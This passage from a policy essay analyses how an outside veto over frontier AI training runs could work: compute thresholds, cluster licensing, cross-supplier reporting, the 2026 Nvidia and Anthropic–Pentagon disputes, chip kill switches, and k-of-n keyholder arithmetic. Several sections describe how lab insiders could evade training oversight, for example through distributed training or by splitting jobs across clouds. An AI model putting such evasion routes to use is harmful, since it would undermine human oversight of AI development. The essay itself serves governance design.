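Training over the ordinary internet is further behind. *Covenant-72B* (2026) presents a model with 72 billion parameters (another word for weights), which anyone with suitable machines could help to train. Two earlier projects of this kind, INTELLECT-1 and Psyche Consilience, had 10 billion and 40 billion, and accepted only approved participants. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter for each token (a short piece of text), INTELLECT-1 took about 6×10^22 FLOP for its trillion tokens. If Covenant-72B used the same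 amount of text, it took:

6 × 72×10^9 × 10^12 = 4.3×10^23 FLOP,

or less than a thousandth of Grok 4.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* finds that the compute used in such training is growing about 20-fold a year. At that rate, it would grow from Covenant-72B's level to 5×10^26 FLOP in under two and a half years. Epoch considers frontier-scale training over the internet technically feasible but thinks its developers are unlikely to gather a frontier amount of compute this decade. Frontier training compute is also growing, by about fivefold a year, so catching up would take around five years even if both trends held.

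Insiders have little reason to recruit volunteers for a secret project. They would benefit more from methods that make it easier to train on machines in scattered places. Barnett notes that frontier AI companies also publish research on these methods.

Possible responses range from fairly mild to very intrusive. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or lowering the size at which monitoring begins. Internet providers could look for traffic patterns that suggest distributed training, but they would have to monitor a great many innocent customers, and Barnett doubts this would catch a competent adversary.

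### Work divided among suppliers

A lab could split its work among several cloud operators to stay below the threshold at each one, much as some bank customers break up large payments to avoid a report. Seferis and Fist argue that suppliers could probably detect this by sharing their records. They expect fewer than ten suppliers to be able to host frontier training, so the exchange would be manageable. A central body would add up each customer's large jobs over time and across suppliers, using code numbers in place of names, and send inspectors when the total looked suspicious.

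The paper argues from assumptions about what suppliers can measure and doesn't test the method on real customers. It also accepts false alarms, on the grounds that an unnecessary inspection is better than a missed training run. The main weakness it identifies is that future training methods might need so little communication that suppliers couldn't tell which jobs belonged together.

Adding up a customer's compute doesn't help much with the largest labs. At 40% utilisation, all the compute OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 would pass 10^26 FLOP in about 40 hours. The central body would raise an alarm every other day without learning anything beyond OpenAI's size. The method is better suited to detecting an unknown company that suddenly uses as much compute as a frontier lab. To restrain a known lab, the gatekeeper has to count the compute used for each model, as FlexHEG's receipts would.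 If those records leaked, the lab's competitors might learn a lot from them.

### Gating clusters instead of runs

A gatekeeper could license every cluster above a certain size, whatever its use, and so avoid the need to identify training. Two of the proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* would license or monitor clusters of at least 10^17 or 10^18 operations per second (about 100 or 1,000 H100s). A third would start at 16 H100s.

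A group of 16 chips could do little harm by training from scratch. At 40% utilisation it would manage about 2×10^23 FLOP a year, so a run of 10^24 would take five years. But it could run many existing models and do a useful amount of further training, so the low limit covers a real danger. The limit also covers university departments and small companies, which would have to register or apply for a licence before doing work that has never needed one.

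Cluster limits would help stop employees who left with a copy of a model from training it elsewhere. They would do much less to stop the leaders of a frontier lab, because every frontier lab needs large clusters for its normal business and would presumably get a licence for them. The gatekeeper then couldn't tell what the lab was running, as with a plain chip licence.

### How governments could lose the option

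Barnett's August 2026 paper addresses a larger problem than insiders, which is whether governments that later wanted to stop dangerous AI development would still be able to. It considers a more ambitious version of the same gate, in which governments ban training above a threshold, move large clusters into monitored data centres, and verify one another's compliance.

Governments could gradually lose the ability to block dangerous training runs. As long as training a dangerous model takes a huge cluster, they have to watch only a few data centres. As algorithms improve, smaller clusters will be enough, and there are many more of those. Meanwhile, companies and smugglers keep spreading chips around the world. Once somebody has trained a dangerous model, governments have to watch every group of chips that could run it, and some of those groups may contain only a few chips.

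Ordering the developer to delete the model wouldn't undo the training run. Training leaves copies of the weights on many chips and in many checkpoints, and nobody knows how to prove that all of them are gone. Barnett adds that the developer could extract the weights from secure hardware much more easily than an outside thief could. A gate on training therefore has to work before the model exists, which means it misses the models that labs have already trained.

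The paper lists 15 developments that could make restraint harder and judges whether governments could reverse them:

- **Almost impossible to reverse:** continued algorithmic progress, new methods that include heavier use of inference, and the creation or release of dangerous or autonomous models.
- **Difficult:** losing track of chips or chip production, advances in distributed training, failed restrictions on research, society's dependence on AI, and geopolitical changes.
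- **Reversible:** sabotage of monitoring equipment, the political influence of AI companies, states' refusal of inspections, and weak enforcement.

Barnett supports these judgements with arguments rather than measurements, but they explain why a threshold would be hard to maintain for long. Barnett thinks governments that wanted to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably have to restrict research into more efficient training methods, and might track researchers and interview them regularly. That would intrude severely on science, and many of these methods also make harmless AI cheaper. Interviews would achieve much less if AI systems did the research themselves.

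Barnett admits that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, and concludes that governments should act early. But the same uncertainty makes it hard to say when action would be too early, or how much surveillance is justified. Some of the recommended measures are fairly modest, such as recording where chips are and protecting whistleblowers. Another recommendation is to restrict small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and encourage them to rent from the cloud instead. That would keep the chips in a few large data centres, where governments could track them more easily, but small buyers would need a cloud operator's permission to use them.

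## Who would check the holders of the veto?

A veto over training runs would move power from AI labs to the companies that control the chips, or to any government that can give those companies orders. In two disputes in 2026, a chip maker and a government reportedly tried to control who could do business with whom, for reasons unrelated to dangerous training. Dividing the veto among several keyholders would guard well against one corrupt keyholder, but hardly at all against a government that could direct most of them. A law could add protection by listing the few permitted reasons for a refusal and letting a court overturn a wrongful refusal within weeks.

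### Nvidia and its customers' customers

In July 2026 Nvidia launched the AI Compute Partnership, which helps smaller cloud companies borrow money for data centres. A new data centre costs billions of dollars before it has enough tenants, so lenders want some assurance that it will earn rent. Nvidia guarantees a minimum revenue on part of the capacity, typically for six years, and takes a share of any rental revenue above that. By 26 July it had committed $36 billion. At the earlier price of about $2 per chip-hour, $36 billion would rent about 340,000 H100s for six years, more than three times the cluster in the worked example.

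The Wall Street Journal then reported that Nvidia had told some of these cloud companies to lease its chips only to customers it approved (summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash*). Nvidia also preferred to spread the capacity over several smaller AI companies rather than let one large customer take most of it. Some cloud companies objected that they should choose their own customers. According to the Journal, Nvidia put some deals on hold, partly because people inside the company worried about antitrust scrutiny.

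Nvidia denied pausing the programme. A spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that it "is still in place and continues to evolve due to high demand". That statement doesn't address the claim about approving customers, which rests on one newspaper's reporting.

If the report is right, Nvidia asked for something close to an outside veto that would need no new law or special chip. A cloud company could reject the condition, but it might then lose the guarantee its lenders were counting on. Nvidia would decide before any training started, without seeing a training plan or having to explain its decision. As an investor in Anthropic, it would also be deciding whether Anthropic's competitors could rent machines.

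Nvidia has a commercial motive for preferring smaller tenants, since the largest buyers can design their own chips and need Nvidia less. That preference would also make it harder for any one lab to assemble a frontier cluster at these sites, which a safety regulator might welcome.

American antitrust law generally lets a company choose its customers, but a dominant supplier can break the law by using that freedom to weaken competition. Competitors who agree to refuse a customer can also be accused of an illegal boycott. Cloud companies would therefore probably need a law permitting them to tell one another about training runs they had refused.

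### A ban on doing business with Anthropic

The second dispute was over contract terms for the use of Claude. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that prohibited its use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In late 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

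On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to drop the restrictions. If it didn't, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or possibly use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services without them.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". He accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations.

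Taken literally, this would have cut off Anthropic's computing power. Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System*, pointed out that Amazon and Google, which run the cloud machines Anthropic needs to operate, are both major Pentagon contractors. Microsoft and SpaceX are also military contractors, and SpaceX began renting Colossus 1 to Anthropic a few months later. The ban extended to the military's suppliers and partners, so it could have reached chip companies as well.

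The dispute was about how the military could use Anthropic's finished models, and nobody had accused the company of a dangerous training run. Yet the ban would have stopped all of its training and most of its service to customers.

A government order that binds every supplier keeps a lab from taking a bad training run to another supplier, but it also leaves a wrongly blocked lab with no other source of compute.

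### How the suppliers responded

Hegseth's formal letter, dated 3 March, was much narrower than his announcement. Amazon, Google and Microsoft interpreted it narrowly, each saying that week that customers could keep using Claude for work unconnected with the Defense Department. None cut off Anthropic's computing power, and Amazon invested more in the company the following month.

The government's lawyers soon backed down as well. According to A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues*, they told the California court that contractors would not lose their military work for using Anthropic elsewhere in their business. They later conceded that no statute authorised the wider ban.

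Hegseth never withdrew the ban, however. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that his department could enforce it quietly by denying future contracts to companies that ignored it. Over a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic to express doubts about working with the company, which feared that the government's measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

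A ban can therefore do damage even if it has no legal basis. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have large legal departments and could wait for a clearer answer. A heavily indebted cloud company that hoped for a military contract might have dropped Anthropic on the first day.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the government had used two supply-chain laws, and one of them allows challenges only in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

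| Government action | What it restricts | Ruling | Effect of the ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hegseth's ban on commercial activity | All business between military contractors and Anthropic | California district court, 27 August: unlawful | Permanent injunction against the ban |
| Designation under section 3252, a defence procurement law | Anthropic's role in supplying national security systems | California district court, 27 August: unlawful | Permanent injunction against the designation |
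| Designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) | Use of Anthropic's products in performing covered military contracts | D.C. Circuit, 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one | The designation stays in force |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for publicly criticising it, and that it had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. Section 3252 concerns adversaries who might sabotage a system, and she saw no reason to suspect Anthropic of planning sabotage.

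The government's whole written case was a four-page memorandum, dated three days after Hegseth's announcement. Its author, Emil Michael, was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic. The department's rules assigned the risk assessment to a different official, though Michael said a reorganisation had moved the job to his office. The law also required Hegseth to determine that no milder measure was available and to explain this to Congress. He stated the conclusion without discussing alternatives, such as ending the contract and using another supplier.

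The D.C. Circuit was interpreting different words. FASCSA covers the risk that someone may sabotage a system or "otherwise manipulate" it, and the majority decided that this doesn't require bad intent. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), published by CCIA, a trade group that supported Anthropic in the case, quotes the majority as looking at "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant deliberate, deceptive subversion.

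The majority also disagreed with Judge Lin about the motive. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority attributed the designation to the failed contract talks, not to Anthropic's public statements. It excused the lack of advance notice because the war with Iran had started within days of the dispute.

The government has some reason to worry about reliability. Endrias and Rozenshtein thought the designation was unlawful, but they accepted that a supplier who can restrict a product during a military operation creates a single point of failure. An outside veto on training could raise the same worry, because a military that relied on one lab's models would indirectly depend on whoever could stop that lab from training new ones.

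The surviving designation restricts what contractors use for military work and doesn't stop Amazon from renting machines to Anthropic. But the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether, on the majority's reasoning, a cloud company could count as a supply-chain risk for threatening to cut off a service over unpaid bills. If so, a cloud operator that refused to host a suspicious training run for a lab with military customers might be designated as Anthropic was.

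The case may not be over. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear it. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

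### Few suppliers, mostly under one government

The five companies that own 71% of the world's AI compute are all American, and so is Nvidia. A US president could pressure them in many ways, including through military contracts, export licences, merger reviews and permits for power plants. Having five owners therefore protects much less against the government than against a dishonest manager at one of the companies.

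Competition authorities already worry about the same companies for commercial reasons. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission reported on investments by Microsoft, Amazon and Google in OpenAI and Anthropic. They warned that such deals could make it harder for other AI developers to get computing power and give the cloud companies sensitive information about the labs. Six months later, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority found that Amazon and Microsoft each received 30% to 40% of British customers' cloud spending.

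A legal duty to check training runs could make this worse. A lab might have to show its plans to Google or Amazon, which sell competing models, unless an auditor examined the plans instead. If the law allowed only approved cloud companies to host large runs, smaller companies might decide that approval wasn't worth the expense.

### Kill switches and backdoors

Nvidia has opposed a veto built into its chips. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that its chips did not and should not contain kill switches or backdoors. He argued that any built-in way to disable a chip would give hackers and hostile governments a target and damage trust in American technology.

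Reber cited the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in 1993. The government could decrypt the chip's messages with a key split between the Commerce Department's standards institute and an office in the Treasury, so that neither could use it alone. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze found a way to use the chip's encryption while defeating the government's access, and the project later collapsed. Both agencies also answered to the president, which made the split a weaker safeguard for anyone who feared the government.

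A few days before Reber's statement, China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator mentioned American politicians' calls for exported chips to report their location. It published no technical evidence, and Nvidia denied the claim. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip. Their suspicion may have been sincere, but it also helped China's own chip makers.

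Reber's argument works best against a secret, remotely operated switch. An offline licence could have a public design that experts had examined, and could work without a connection to the chip. But the keyholder could still stop the chip by not renewing the licence. A foreign buyer would be right to see this as foreign control, and might buy chips that don't require a licence.

The Pentagon reacted similarly when it was the customer. Michael's memorandum said that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation, and called the company an "unacceptable national security threat". Anthropic turned out to have no way to reach a model after delivery, and the government largely abandoned the argument. A customer would be right to have the same fear about a licensed chip, because the licensor could disable it after delivery.

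Nvidia's two positions are also hard to reconcile, if the Journal's report is accurate. The company opposed a technical veto over its chips in 2025 and sought a contractual veto over the chips' users a year later. Nvidia would control the contractual veto itself, while a government would probably control the technical one.

### The case for accepting the risk

Without an outside veto, the labs alone decide whether to pause, as they did in 2026. Boards and employees may restrain a chief executive, but they often depend on that executive for information and promotion. An outside veto would require two parties, instead of one, to agree to a dangerous run.

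A power to refuse is also weaker than a power to command. In 1748, Montesquieu distinguished the right to make a decision from the right to annul somebody else's. A keyholder who can only refuse cannot choose a lab's training data or order it to build a model. A corrupt keyholder might cost a lab $144 million in idle chips over 30 days by refusing a run, or might help somebody seize power by approving one.

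But someone with the power to refuse can use it to make demands. Hegseth did this in February, when his ultimatum left Anthropic to accept his terms or lose its government business and perhaps its suppliers. A keyholder with complete discretion could withhold a signature until the lab offered shares, political support or private access to its models.

A keyholder could also refuse selectively. If it stopped four of the five big American labs and let the other continue, that lab would eventually have the exclusive access to stronger AI that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear. Unlike Buterin's worldwide signatures, a veto aimed at one lab's leaders has to be selective. The fewer reasons the keyholder is allowed for refusing, the safer such a veto is.

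### Dividing the veto

Suppose a licence needs signatures from k of five keyholders. Each keyholder has an independent 10% chance of being captured, meaning that someone controls them through bribery, threats or hacking. Keyholders always vote the wrong way if captured and the right way otherwise.

A bad run gets approval if at least k keyholders are captured. A good run fails if fewer than k honest keyholders remain. If three signatures are needed, either mistake requires at least three captured keyholders, and the chance of that is:

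10 × 0.1^3 × 0.9^2 + 5 × 0.1^4 × 0.9 + 0.1^5 = 0.00856, or 0.86%.

| Signatures needed | Chance of approving a bad run | Chance of refusing a good run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 0.86% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

A single keyholder would have a 10% chance of wrongly approving a run and a 10% chance of wrongly blocking one, so a 3-of-5 rule reduces both risks more than tenfold. Requiring all five signatures makes a wrongful approval extremely unlikely, but anyone who controls one keyholder can then stop every run. Similarly, any deputy in the old Polish-Lithuanian parliament could block its decisions. Foreign powers bribed deputies to do so, and by the mid-eighteenth century the parliament could pass hardly any laws.

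A 4-of-5 rule might still be better than 3-of-5, because approving a bad run could do so much more harm than refusing a good one. Suppose one application in 100 is bad. Requiring four signatures instead of three lowers the chance of approving that application by 0.81 percentage points, but raises the chance of refusing each of the other 99 by 7.29 points. The change is worthwhile if a wrongful approval is more than about 890 times as harmful as a wrongful refusal. If a wrongful refusal costs $144 million, a wrongful approval would have to do more than about $128 billion in harm. A successful coup would probably exceed that, but most misuse of a model would not.

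### When one government can direct everyone

These calculations assume that whoever captures one keyholder gains no influence over the others. Suppose instead that there is a 5% chance that one government can direct all five and orders the wrong decision. No choice of k can then bring either risk below 5%. For a 3-of-5 rule, the risk is:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.00856 = 0.058, or 5.8%.

Adding more keyholders barely helps. A 4-of-7 rule would lower the independent risk from 0.86% to 0.27%, but the total would still be 5.3%.

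Limiting how many keyholders any one government can direct is more effective. If a government can direct only two of the five, it still needs another captured keyholder to get its way, and the total risk under a 3-of-5 rule falls to 2.2%, or to 1.1% if it can direct only one. Nobody has measured the real probabilities, but the comparison doesn't depend much on the exact numbers. Under a 3-of-5 rule, no government, company or person should be able to influence three keyholders.

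### Who could hold a key?

An obvious panel for an American lab would include an independent member of its board, an outside auditor, its compute supplier, a US government agency and a foreign or international body. This panel fails the test twice, even though it looks like a good mixture.

The US government can direct its own agency, pressure the supplier through military contracts, and perhaps threaten the auditor's accreditation. The lab's chief executive might influence the board member, pay the auditor, and be the supplier's largest customer. Either could therefore influence three keyholders, which is enough to approve or refuse a run.

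Some changes would make the keyholders harder to influence. A public body could assign auditors by lottery and pay them from a levy on all labs, so that no lab could choose or dismiss its own. The supplier could give up its vote but still refuse to run anything without enough valid signatures. A retired judge with a fixed term could take the supplier's place as a keyholder. Two allied countries could each hold a key instead of the US agency and the international body. The chief executive would then have influence over one or two keyholders, and the White House over perhaps two.

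Two foreign keyholders couldn't approve or block a run by themselves, but American politicians might still object to giving them any say over an American company. Allied governments also depend on the United States for chips and military protection, so they might follow its wishes more often than is assumed in the arithmetic.

A panel of honest keyholders can still fail if they all rely on the same evidence. If all five read one auditor's report, and an insider has hidden harmful training data from that auditor, they will approve the run. Two audit teams working separately would reduce this risk, but they would cost more and give more people access to the lab's secrets.

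The internet's address system is a working example of shared control. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates it, protects the root of the system with a master cryptographic key. ICANN can use the key at two secure sites, each of which has seven outside volunteers from different countries, and it normally needs at least three of a site's volunteers to do so. The volunteers help keep a routine process honest, but they do not have to judge whether a powerful company's project is safe.

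### Should an expired licence stop the run?

Keyholders may also fail to decide in time. In February 2020, ICANN postponed a signing ceremony because a safe wouldn't open. At the next ceremony, during the Covid pandemic, it prepared nine months of signatures in advance because the volunteers couldn't travel. A chip licence would need a similar plan for broken equipment and absent people.

If an expired licence stops the run, a keyholder's silence has the same effect as a refusal. If each honest keyholder misses the deadline 10% of the time, the chance of stopping a good run under a 3-of-5 rule rises from 0.86% to 5.1%. If silence instead counts as a signature, that chance stays at 0.86%, but the chance of approving a bad run rises to 5.1%.

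If the keyholders don't respond to a lab's request to start a new frontier run, the lab should not be allowed to start. Otherwise a chief executive could get approval by delaying the keyholders instead of persuading them. The lab should have time to apply early, because it plans its computing power many months ahead.

Stopping a run that the keyholders have already approved leaves an expensive cluster idle, so the licence could include one seven-day grace period. After that, the chips would stop training until the keyholders renewed the licence. A deliberate refusal to renew would take effect immediately if the hardware allowed it.

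In either case, the lab should still be able to serve its customers. A strict expiry rule would therefore work much better with a cap on the connections between chips, or with a design such as FlexHEG, than with a plain licence.

### Reasons and deadlines

The law could limit keyholders to a short list of reasons for refusing a run:

1. The lab's board has not approved it.
2. The assigned auditor has not examined the data, the training goals and the plans for access to the model, or has found a specified fault in them.
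3. The lab is departing from the plan that the auditor approved.
4. The lab has falsified its records or blocked an inspection.

A keyholder could not base a refusal on dislike of the lab's public statements, a wish for better contract terms or a preference for a competitor. If it did refuse, it would have to put its reason and evidence in writing and tell the lab how to correct the problem.

The Anthropic case suggests that a duty to give reasons isn't enough. Section 3252 required a written determination, but Hegseth's contained almost no reasoning. A stricter law could cancel any refusal that lacked specific evidence and bar anyone negotiating a contract with the lab from taking part in the decision. It would also need precise definitions, since the D.C. Circuit's ruling depended largely on the meaning of "manipulate".

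Deadlines matter because a slow review can do as much damage as a refusal. If 100,000 chips sat idle during a 14-day review, the lab would lose about $67 million. It would lose much less if it applied while still preparing the run. The keyholders could ask for more time once, but they would have to name the missing evidence.

### Could a court act in time?

In California, Judge Lin issued a preliminary injunction 17 days after Anthropic sued and a final ruling after 171 days. The D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation and took 200 days to decide the case, even on an expedited schedule. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* notes that the appeals court was reluctant to interfere with military procurement during a war. A lab could have finished the 145-day run before either court reached a final decision.

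A special court could instead decide within 14 days whether a refusal should stand while the case continued. A run that hadn't started should normally wait for that decision, because the lab could complete almost a tenth of the training in 14 days. The judges would need technical advisers and a way to examine secret evidence. The law should require them to decide for themselves whether a permitted reason for the refusal existed. Otherwise they might defer to any government that mentioned national security.

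Labs would appeal against refusals, but nobody would have much reason to appeal against a corrupt approval. Unless the law gave someone the right to challenge approvals, the court would correct only mistaken refusals. The law could give that right to any keyholder who had voted against the run, and to lab employees with evidence that the application was false.

### A duty to treat labs equally

Suppliers could still use their market power outside the formal process. A neutrality rule would require a cloud operator to serve every lab with a valid approval on the same terms, including its own lab. Railways and telephone companies have long had a similar duty not to discriminate unfairly among customers. The rule would prevent Google from delaying Anthropic's run to help DeepMind, and would probably forbid the kind of approval right that Nvidia reportedly wanted.

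The rule would have to leave room for ordinary business. SpaceX might really need Colossus 1 for its own work, and no law could sensibly force it to rent out the machines forever. But a law could require SpaceX to let an approved run finish before taking the machines back. Employees who check approvals would also have to avoid sharing what they learn with colleagues who work on competing models.

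Governments would need limits too. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court allowed the gun-rights group to sue a New York regulator it accused of pressing insurers to drop it. Judge Lin relied on that decision in Anthropic's case. A company that sues still needs evidence of the pressure, so the law could require officials to record every contact with a supplier or keyholder about a particular lab. Those records would help if an official had demanded a refusal in a meeting, but much less if a cloud company refused without being asked because it feared losing its next military contract.
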